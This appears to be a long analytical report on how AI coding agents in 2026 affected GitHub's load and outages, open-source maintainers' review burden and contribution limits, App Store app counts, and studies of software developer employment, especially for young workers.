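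GitHub merged about 3 million pull requests a day at its spring peak, so the fault affected only a tiny share. Gergely reports that GitHub's chief operating officer made a similar comparison, and that Can Duruk, an engineer at Modal, one of the affected companies, objected to it. Duruk argued that customers rely on GitHub to merge what they approved, and that a small percentage doesn't reassure a company whose code GitHub has scrambled.

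Too much traffic caused the search failure on 27 April, but Fedorov wrote that the likely source was a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and that GitHub was still investigating. He acknowledged that GitHub hadn't yet isolated the search system from the rest of the site. Growth may have left GitHub with less spare capacity to absorb an attack, but the incident isn't direct evidence of more programming.

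The next day Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the software company HashiCorp and had used GitHub for 18 years, announced that he was moving his open-source terminal program, Ghostty, off the site. He had tracked outages for a month and found that they hurt his work almost every day. On the day he wrote the announcement, a GitHub Actions outage kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours. He wrote that GitHub "is no longer a place for serious work" if it blocks people for hours every day.

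An unofficial tracker supports his complaint. It put GitHub's uptime over 90 days at 85.51%, so some part of the site, though not necessarily all of it, had problems for about three and a half hours a day on average. Someone who only pushes code may not notice that search has failed, but a maintainer who reviews, tests and merges all day depends on nearly every part.

GitHub counted 10 incidents that degraded its services in April, nine in May and six in June. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight in October. Monthly merges roughly doubled between the spring and September, according to the estimates given earlier, but incidents didn't increase with activity. The counts don't distinguish a brief slowdown from a six-hour failure, but they suggest that outages depend at least as much on how GitHub prepares for the load as on the load.

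### Did GitHub plan too late?

Gergely argues that GitHub caused much of the trouble itself. GitLab and Bitbucket, its closest competitors, went down less, and companies such as Vercel and Sentry kept their services running through record growth. By July 2025, three months before GitHub started its own plan for tenfold growth, Google's engineers were preparing for ten times as much code. Microsoft could also give GitHub more money and computers than most competitors had available.

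Gergely only presumes that GitLab and Bitbucket grew similarly and gives no figures for either, which weakens the comparison. Agents may have added more to GitHub's load than to theirs, since Copilot's coding agent works on GitHub itself. GitHub also stores a lot of connected information about each project, which makes it harder to spread over extra machines than a service that handles every request separately. Gergely acknowledges this, and also that 18-year-old software is hard to change when customers depend on it.

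GitHub was also moving its systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It began the move in October 2025 because its own data centers were short of space, and expected to need 12 months. According to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, chief operating officer Daigle said a year later that the move was roughly 60% complete. The German technology site ComputerBase reported that GitHub now plans to finish in 2027. GitHub was short of space before the winter's new models arrived, so agents can't be the only cause of the shortage.

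### Four million cores and a new way to store code

The capacity GitHub has added is better evidence of growth than its outages are. Tom's Hardware reported that GitHub added 4 million processor cores, 160 petabytes of storage and 50 terabits per second of network capacity during 2026. Poor management can also cause outages, but a company has little reason to add so much capacity unless it expects to use it. Some of the new capacity may, however, replace machines in the data centers GitHub is leaving.

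GitHub is also changing how it stores code. Its current system, Spokes, keeps five full copies of each repository. All the copies take part in every push, so a push is only as fast as the slowest copy, according to Brian Celenza, a GitHub engineer quoted in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026).

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being slow at any moment, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, with five copies and 9.6% with ten. Adding copies would let more people and programs read a repository at once, but each addition would slow down pushes.

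This was a reasonable compromise when people did most of the pushing. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) noted that "most users don't push often at all", although a few projects already behaved in ways GitHub hadn't foreseen. Agents push more often, after small steps, and each push can set off thousands of reads as test programs copy the repository and security tools scan it.

Reads make up nearly all of GitHub's Git traffic. GitHub handled 473.3 billion Git events in August 2026 but received only 3.35 billion pushes in September. Total Git events had grown 2.2-fold from 218.2 billion in September 2025, while pushes grew 4.9-fold over roughly the same period. This helps explain why GitHub's load rose much less than the totals in its announcements.

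GitHub built its new storage design so that thousands of agents can push to one repository at once (Raman and Celenza, 2026, *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture*). Copies of a repository have to agree only on which commit is the latest on a branch. Storing the files, checking that they are complete and scanning them for leaked passwords can happen separately. The files go into Azure's storage service, and GitHub can add computers to process them without adding full copies of each repository. In GitHub's internal tests, the system handled up to 35 times as many writes.

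### Cheap to write, slow to review

Adding servers doesn't give maintainers more time to review pull requests. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the increase at Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying large collections of data. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

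Lamb's explanation is that opening a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one. An agent can write a plausible fix from a one-sentence request, but the maintainer still has to work out whether the problem exists, whether the fix addresses its cause and what else it might break. This imbalance can leave a project worse off even when it receives more good fixes. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a maintainer has five hours a week for review and spends 30 minutes on each pull request.

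| In one week | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from outsiders | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, worth merging | 6 | 10 |
| Time needed to review them all | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Number the maintainer can review | 10 | 10 |
| Good ones merged, if she picks at random | 6 | 2.5 |

A chart of pull requests opened would show fourfold growth, even though the project merged fewer than half as many good fixes. Maintainers don't pick pull requests at random, but agents have made it harder to pick well. Wiles (2026), an enthusiastic user of AI himself, points out in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that the work of preparing a contribution used to be a natural barrier. Lamb used to treat that effort as a sign that someone cared about the project and deserved a careful answer. Now a long description and a full set of tests may have taken the contributor a minute.

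Reviewing also used to train new contributors who might later help run the project. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) complains that his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, so neither side learns much. He adds that he could talk to an agent directly if he wanted to discuss the code with one.

Some contributors may care more about their GitHub profile than about the project. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, notes that recruiters look at these profiles and that an agent can find a project, find a fault in it and propose a fix for someone who has never used the project. Neil presents this motive as a suspicion, and Lamb thinks most of the people involved mean well.

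Careful review can greatly change what goes into the software. One DataFusion pull request began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and the project merged a version with 191. But reviewing changes one at a time can miss a larger problem. Several people sent patches for particular kinds of database query, which would have looked like steady progress to anyone counting merged pull requests, but each patch caused new bugs that produced wrong answers. The maintainers stopped taking these patches and began designing a general solution.

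### How projects limited contributions

DataFusion now limits contributors who can't change the project directly to three open pull requests at a time. It asks that agents open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and it closes pull requests whose authors ignore questions or paste in an agent's answers. It also moved automated tests to contributors' own copies of the project, which cut the wait for tests to start from sometimes more than seven hours in the autumn to minutes. The same tests still run on GitHub, but they use the contributor's allowance instead of the project's.

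Other projects went further. MacManus (2026) reported in September, in *PRs NOT Welcome*, that the drawing program tldraw doesn't accept outside pull requests and that Flue, a toolkit for building agents, closes them all and turns each into a bug report or a discussion. If Flue's maintainers like a proposed fix, they can have their own agent write it, in which case one fix would count as two pull requests opened and one merged.

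curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, as Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, describes. In November, ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, ended a program that paid contributors, according to Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, who also lists the Rust programming language and the Godot game engine among projects with tighter rules.

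Miguel de Icaza, a veteran open-source programmer, argues in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that rules about disclosing AI use punish people for being honest, while others keep quiet and get their code in. He sent Godot a small fix that his team had already tested in a live product and said that he had used AI. Godot rejected the fix under its guidelines. His team has another 60 to 80 improvements that it can keep in its own version of Godot, where other users won't benefit.

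### GitHub's own controls

GitHub acknowledged in 2026 that the growing volume of contributions had strained several communities. On 6 May, the day before Microsoft published its report, *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that GitHub was introducing limits on contributions and a way to hide closed pull requests from the public.

In June, GitHub introduced its main control, which lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each user without write access can have open. A user who reaches the limit has to close one or get one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub began letting organizations apply one limit to all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). According to GitHub, maintainers can also restrict pull requests to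 chosen collaborators or turn them off entirely. By October, GitHub had also restricted private reports of security flaws (Vaughan-Nichols, *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

A per-account cap on pull requests can stop one account from opening a dozen in an evening, but it doesn't limit how many accounts open them. With a cap of three, 200 newcomers could still send a project 600 pull requests at once. DataFusion's pull request total was still rising in December, after the project had introduced its cap.

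Chiang argues that limits on outsiders also do nothing to stop attacks through contributors whom a project already trusts. In two attacks, a hidden back door in the compression tool xz and a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud, the malicious releases came from established developer accounts. Preventing such attacks takes careful review and control over who can publish, and a maintainer with 500 open pull requests has less time for both.

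### Maintainers who are better off

De Icaza's experience as a maintainer has been much better. He runs SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for adding a terminal to an app, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives. The early ones were often wrong, but over the past year most have come close to a proper solution. People who would once have only reported a bug now send a fix.

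He has Claude and ChatGPT review each contribution before he reads it line by line, and he pays for them himself. He says they catch design flaws that would take him hours to find. If AI cut the time per review from 30 minutes to 10 in the example above, the maintainer could review 30 of the 40 pull requests and merge seven or eight good ones, which is more than before agents were in use. This helps only if the shorter reviews are good enough. Lamb has seen maintainers approve changes apparently because an agent had approved them, and he blames this practice for worse code.

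The two also seem to receive different kinds of contributions. De Icaza assumes that each pull request comes from someone who ran into a problem while using his library. Lamb suspects that many of his come from people who asked an agent to find bugs in projects they don't use, and he now plans to give most of his attention to DataFusion's users.

Some teams now use agents to help handle issues and pull requests. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI apps, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. Vercel then set up agents that reproduce a bug, write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge. Four weeks later, Vercel reported that the agents wrote 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70% to 80% of issues, though a closed issue isn't always solved. Fred Schott, who created the web framework Astro, told MacManus that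 a similar system had let his team catch up after five years of receiving issues faster than it could handle them.

### How common the problem is

People with 500 open pull requests are more likely to write about it than people with five, so these accounts can't show how many projects have a problem. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output, or with a similar term. Removing false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, or 0.76% of those searched. Two repositories, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python toolkit Click, accounted for 42% of these pull requests, and half of the 76 had no more than four or five.

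The count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026, though it had stopped growing by May. It is certainly too low, because most maintainers who close a bad pull request don't label it. DataFusion, for example, labels suspicious ones "Prolific Author", which the search terms wouldn't match, and its surge came after the data ended. Raskin and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 294 repositories that didn't depend on such labels. It found that the number of pull requests rose in 2025 while the share merged fell, and that one-time contributors did worse relative to others than before.

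Even so, unwanted contributions to popular projects probably account for little of the growth in GitHub's totals. If the search found only 1 in 100 of them, there were about 33,500 in July, compared with the 2.3 million pull requests by agents that Microsoft counted in March. Far more of the growth must come from people using agents in projects where they are already welcome, including their own.

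The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, at least half of whom opened only one. A cap on each author's open pull requests would do little to stop these single submissions, but they were also among the easiest to handle. The typical one changed 37 lines, drew one comment and was closed within three days. Lamb's hardest cases, by contrast, took several rounds of review because they looked good enough to merge.

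Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases, and in 1% only after a maintainer asked. People who disclose it and send good work are less likely to end up in such a sample, so the rate for all AI-assisted pull requests may be higher. Still, a project that relies on disclosure to keep out careless work will miss a lot of it.

Companies mostly avoid unwanted pull requests from strangers, who can't submit them to private repositories. But their engineers still have to review what colleagues' agents produce. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews after firms adopted agents, which is the closest equivalent to DataFusion's backlog.

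## New software products and programmers' jobs

If agents help people finish more software, the increase should also show up in the places where people get their programs. App stores are the easiest of these to check. An app in Apple's store has passed Apple's review and anyone with an iPhone can install it, whereas a new GitHub repository can be empty.

### New apps doubled, but downloads hardly rose

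Two research firms, Sensor Tower and Appfigures, estimate how many new apps appear in Apple's App Store. The table shows year-on-year growth in brackets.

| Period | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | About 600,000 (+30%) | 557,000 (+24%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 (+84%) | No count (+80%) |
| First half of 2026 | About 560,000 (doubled) | No figure |

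Most of Sensor Tower's figures come from Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, and the half-year count comes from Sellers's *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (2026). The 2024 figure is calculated from the 30% growth. Appfigures' annual counts come from its *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), which was published on 5 December, before the year ended. The 80% figure comes from Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave*, which also reports 60% growth across Apple's and Google's stores combined.

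MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* advises taking such firms' estimates "with a large grain of salt", but finds the boom believable. The two firms also report similar growth rates. Subtracting the first-quarter figure from the half-year total leaves about 324,000 new apps for the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, so growth was still speeding up.

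The number of new iPhone apps had been flat for three years before 2025, but in December 2025 it was 60% higher than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*. That timing fits Microsoft's account of the winter's new models. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of new apps grew slightly faster than pushes to GitHub and almost twice as fast as new repositories. This is good evidence that the extra activity on GitHub wasn't all unfinished code.

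Part of the rise is a recovery from a long decline. Tilley reports that the number of new apps fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, which implies roughly 890,000 in 2016. The 2025 total was therefore still about a third below the 2016 level, when nobody had a coding agent. At the pace of the first half, 2026 would end with about 1.1 million new apps.

Some reports confuse new apps with submissions. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that submissions doubled, but Sensor Tower found that the number of apps released doubled. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) reports that Apple, at its developer conference in June, put submissions at over 1,000 an hour. Sensor Tower's half-year count works out at only about 130 new apps an hour. The other submissions are probably updates to existing apps and apps that Apple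 rejected or developers sent in again.

Mendes's *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (2026) reports that downloads rose just 2% in the first half of 2026. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* concludes in its headline that nobody is downloading the new apps. The 2% figure can't show that, because it covers the whole store and doesn't separate new apps from old ones. It also doesn't measure how much people use the apps they already have.

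Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps that appeared each month in each of four marketplaces. They measured an app's use by its downloads or ratings in its first three months.

| Marketplace | New apps since mid-2025 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | Sharp acceleration | No increase |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | Sharp acceleration | No increase |
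| Google Play | Milder increase | No increase |
| SourceForge (mostly open-source programs) | Little change | No increase |

If the number of new apps doubles and their total use stays the same, the average new app gets half as much use. The drop was uneven, with a growing share of new apps failing to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues found little evidence that people were switching to niche apps that suit them better, which could have made the change a gain. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people just hadn't found them within three months, a short time for an unknown app to attract users.

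The gap the same researchers found between commits and releases on GitHub is part of a longer decline that starts with lines of code. This table shows developers' output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
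| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release here is a published version, so an update to an old program counts the same as a new program. The 30% gain in releases is much smaller than the growth in iPhone apps, partly because the App Store count also includes apps by people who had never published one before.

App stores also leave out a lot of useful software. Demirer and colleagues point out that their data exclude programs that companies buy or build for their own use. If an accountant has Claude write a tool for her own office, the tool doesn't appear in any of these counts, even if it saves her a day a week.

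### How cheaper software could create jobs

Employment data cover programmers at all kinds of companies, including those that don't release their software through a store. Microsoft reports that the number of software developers in the United States reached about 2.2 million in 2025, a record and 8.5% more than in 2024. In March 2026, the number was about 4% higher than in March 2025. Microsoft sees this as evidence that AI may be increasing demand for developers, but says it is too early to know the full effect.

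The argument is that AI lets each developer produce more, which makes software cheaper, so companies order more of it. Whether this creates or destroys jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If *e* is 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 2%.

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of software each developer produces by *A*. The effect on employment follows in three steps:

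1. Each unit of software takes 1/*A* as much labor, so its price falls to 1/*A* of the old price.
2. Buyers respond to the lower price, and the quantity they want is multiplied by *A*^*e*.
3. Producing that quantity takes *A*^*e* ÷ *A* = *A*^(*e*−1) times as many developers as before.

With *A* = 1.5, the price falls by a third, and the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of demand | Software produced | Developers employed |
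|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | No change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |
| 2 | +125% | +50% |

Developers' employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. A bigger *A* makes the rise or fall larger but never reverses it, so very productive agents increase developers' employment only if demand is elastic.

The formula assumes that developers' pay is the only cost of software, that their wages don't change and that sellers pass on the whole saving. If sellers pass on only half the saving, cutting prices by a sixth instead of a third, output rises by only 31% at an elasticity of 1.5, and employment falls by 12%. The formula also assumes that developers write all the software. If an accountant builds her own tool instead of hiring someone, demand can grow without creating a job for a developer.

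*A* also has to measure finished software, not code, because using the growth in pushes would exaggerate the effect. With the 30% increase in releases, employment would rise by 14% at an elasticity of 1.5 and fall by 12% at 0.5. Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished work at companies that adopted agents. If they are right, *A* is close to 1 and employment should hardly change through this channel, whatever the elasticity.

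The best case for elastic demand comes from history. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2026) found that the inflation-adjusted value of US software output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of developers kept rising because total output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year. He sees no reason why another 50% gain in productivity should end a pattern that has lasted for decades.

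Bessen's figures imply that productivity grew about 4.2% a year over the whole period. If the 9.3% covers the same years and lower prices caused all the growth in demand, the elasticity was about 2. But people also bought more software because they got smartphones and faster internet connections, and would have done so even if prices hadn't fallen. The true elasticity is therefore probably lower, and these data can't show whether it is above 1.

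Bessen also describes how such a pattern can end. Machines eliminated most of the labor needed to make cloth in the 19th century, yet textile employment grew because people bought much more cloth. By the middle of the 20th century, people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. The flat use of new apps looks a little like this, though most developers don't make phone apps. Bessen expects people to remain necessary to design and check software, at least in the near future. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, also reject predictions of mass replacement.

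### How precise the employment figures are

Microsoft's numbers come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of a sample of households. Software developers are a small part of that sample. *AI and Coder Employment*, a study by two Federal Reserve economists, estimates that they made up about 1.4% of employed people in 2022 (Crane and Soto, 2026).

If the survey reaches 50,000 employed people in a month, which is close to its real size, about 700 of them would be software developers. That number would typically vary by chance by about 26 (the square root of 700), or 3.8%. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, and for the change between two separate months it is about 10 percentage points. The 4% increase to March 2026 that Microsoft reports is therefore compatible with anything from a 6% fall to a 14% rise.

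This calculation is rough because the survey interviews many of the same households again a year later, which narrows the margin, and picks homes in clusters, which widens it. An annual average is more reliable because it includes about three times as many different people. By the same method, the margin for the 8.5% is about 6 points, so the number of developers probably rose in 2025, but the increase could have been anywhere from 2% to 15%. The 2025 average also leaves out October, for which the survey has no data.

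The number of developers is uncertain. Bessen gives 2.5 million for February 2026, while Microsoft describes the March figure as only 4% higher than a year earlier. These figures are inconsistent unless March 2025 was far above that year's average of 2.2 million. Either the two sources define developers differently or the monthly numbers vary a good deal.

Taken at face value, Microsoft's two growth rates don't support its argument. Growth was 8.5% in 2025, most of which came before that winter's new models, and 4% by March 2026, when agents had spread much further. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that agents slowed hiring, but it doesn't suggest that they sped it up either.

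### Slower growth since 2022

Crane and Soto studied a longer period and a broader group. They define "coders" as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, web developers and database administrators. Coders made up about 3.7% of US employment.

Crane and Soto also corrected for a problem with the household survey, which has recently shown less growth in total employment than the government's survey of employers. From March 2023 to March 2024, for example, total employment rose 0.3% in the household survey and 1.2% in the employer survey. They multiplied coders' share of employment in the household survey by total employment in the employer survey.

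| Annual growth in coders' employment | Before ChatGPT | From November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where over 10% of workers are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

To check whether coders just happened to work in struggling industries, Crane and Soto calculated how coders' employment would have changed if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. If a bank's staff grows by 5% and its coders by 2%, the three-point difference is specific to coders. After this correction, growth in coders' employment was still about 3 percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT.

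One year of 8.5% growth for software developers and three years of about 1% growth for all coders can both be right. Some of the increase in developers may come from changes in job titles, since the number of people called "computer programmers" has been shrinking for decades. When a company replaces a departing programmer with a "software developer", Microsoft's count rises by one but Crane and Soto's stays the same.

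The slowdown alone doesn't show that AI reduced demand for coders. In 2022, interest rates rose and a change in US tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs. The tax change could affect coders more than their colleagues in the same industry, so the correction wouldn't remove its effect. Crane and Soto also note that elastic demand is more likely to show in the long run, once companies have time to develop new products. Demand could therefore increase after an early slowdown.

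Unemployment data show little sign of mass displacement. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, compared occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or help with. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The institute also found little evidence that AI had reduced job postings in the most exposed occupations. But postings have become harder to interpret, because AI makes them easier to write and employers may post jobs they have less intention of filling.

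### Fewer jobs for beginners

Payroll records avoid most of the sampling noise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service representatives.

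They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all workers in the sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

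The drop came from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations weren't leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to carry out whole tasks. Young workers' employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work.

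Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, charts software developers separately. In the July 2026 release, employment had fallen sharply for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grown for the rest. The first edition of the study found a 20% drop in employment for the youngest developers between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan.

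The headline figures in earlier editions, 13% and then 16% for all exposed occupations, came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler measure, by which the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so comparing it with the earlier figures would exaggerate how fast the gap grew.

### Replies to the payroll study

Critics responded as soon as the first edition came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One objection was that rising interest rates, not AI, had cut hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in occupations more exposed to AI. In the August 2026 edition, the estimated decline for young workers was 18 percentage points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, almost exactly the same as without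 the adjustment. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point decline shrank to 9 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI may be best at what people learn at college, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

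The trend also began before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had roughly reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The boom does not explain the other 17 points, which came afterwards. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines are statistically significant only from 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

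In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the payroll data, it grew by 13 points. The two sources disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration. They agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the disagreement matters less for developers.

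ADP's records also overrepresent large firms, and the sample includes only firms that used ADP throughout. If young developers are joining start-ups instead of big companies, the study would record the drop in hiring at big companies but miss the new jobs at start-ups. In the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say it is uncertain how well the results apply to the wider economy. They also report that the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data.

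### How both trends can be true

Microsoft's total could reach a record despite a fall among beginners because beginners are a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the payroll sample in November 2022. The next table applies a similar share to 100,000 developers, using invented growth rates.

| Developers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | 8,000 | 6,400 | −20% |
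| Older | 92,000 | 101,200 | +10% |
| All | 100,000 | 107,600 | +8% |

The elasticity formula doesn't capture this difference because it treats all developers as interchangeable. Cheaper software can raise demand for people who design systems and review code, while AI does the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give to beginners. Total employment can then rise even if new graduates find it much harder to get hired. This pattern may not last, because hiring fewer beginners now would leave fewer experienced developers in the 2030s.

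Neither trend isolates the effect of agents. Copilot's coding agent and Codex came out in May 2025. Two months later, the gap for young workers was already 15%, having widened by about half a percentage point a month since November 2022. Over the next 11 months, as agents spread, it widened by 4 points, or slightly less than half a point a month. Employers may take a year or more to change their hiring plans, but so far the payroll data show no sudden change that matches the surge in agents' pull requests.

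Changes in total developer employment are also hard to attribute to agents. Some companies may be hiring developers to build AI products, which would raise employment even if agents made no one more productive. Others hired too many people during the pandemic and have since slowed hiring. To separate these causes, researchers need to know which companies use agents, but ADP removes companies' names from its data.

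Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US states by how much people there use Claude, which was the closest they could get to isolating AI's effect on employment. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. But states where many people use Claude probably also have more technology companies, which had their own boom and slump. Raymond and Dillon's study of contract dates comes closer to isolating an AI tool's effect on hiring, but most of its data predate the spread of agents.
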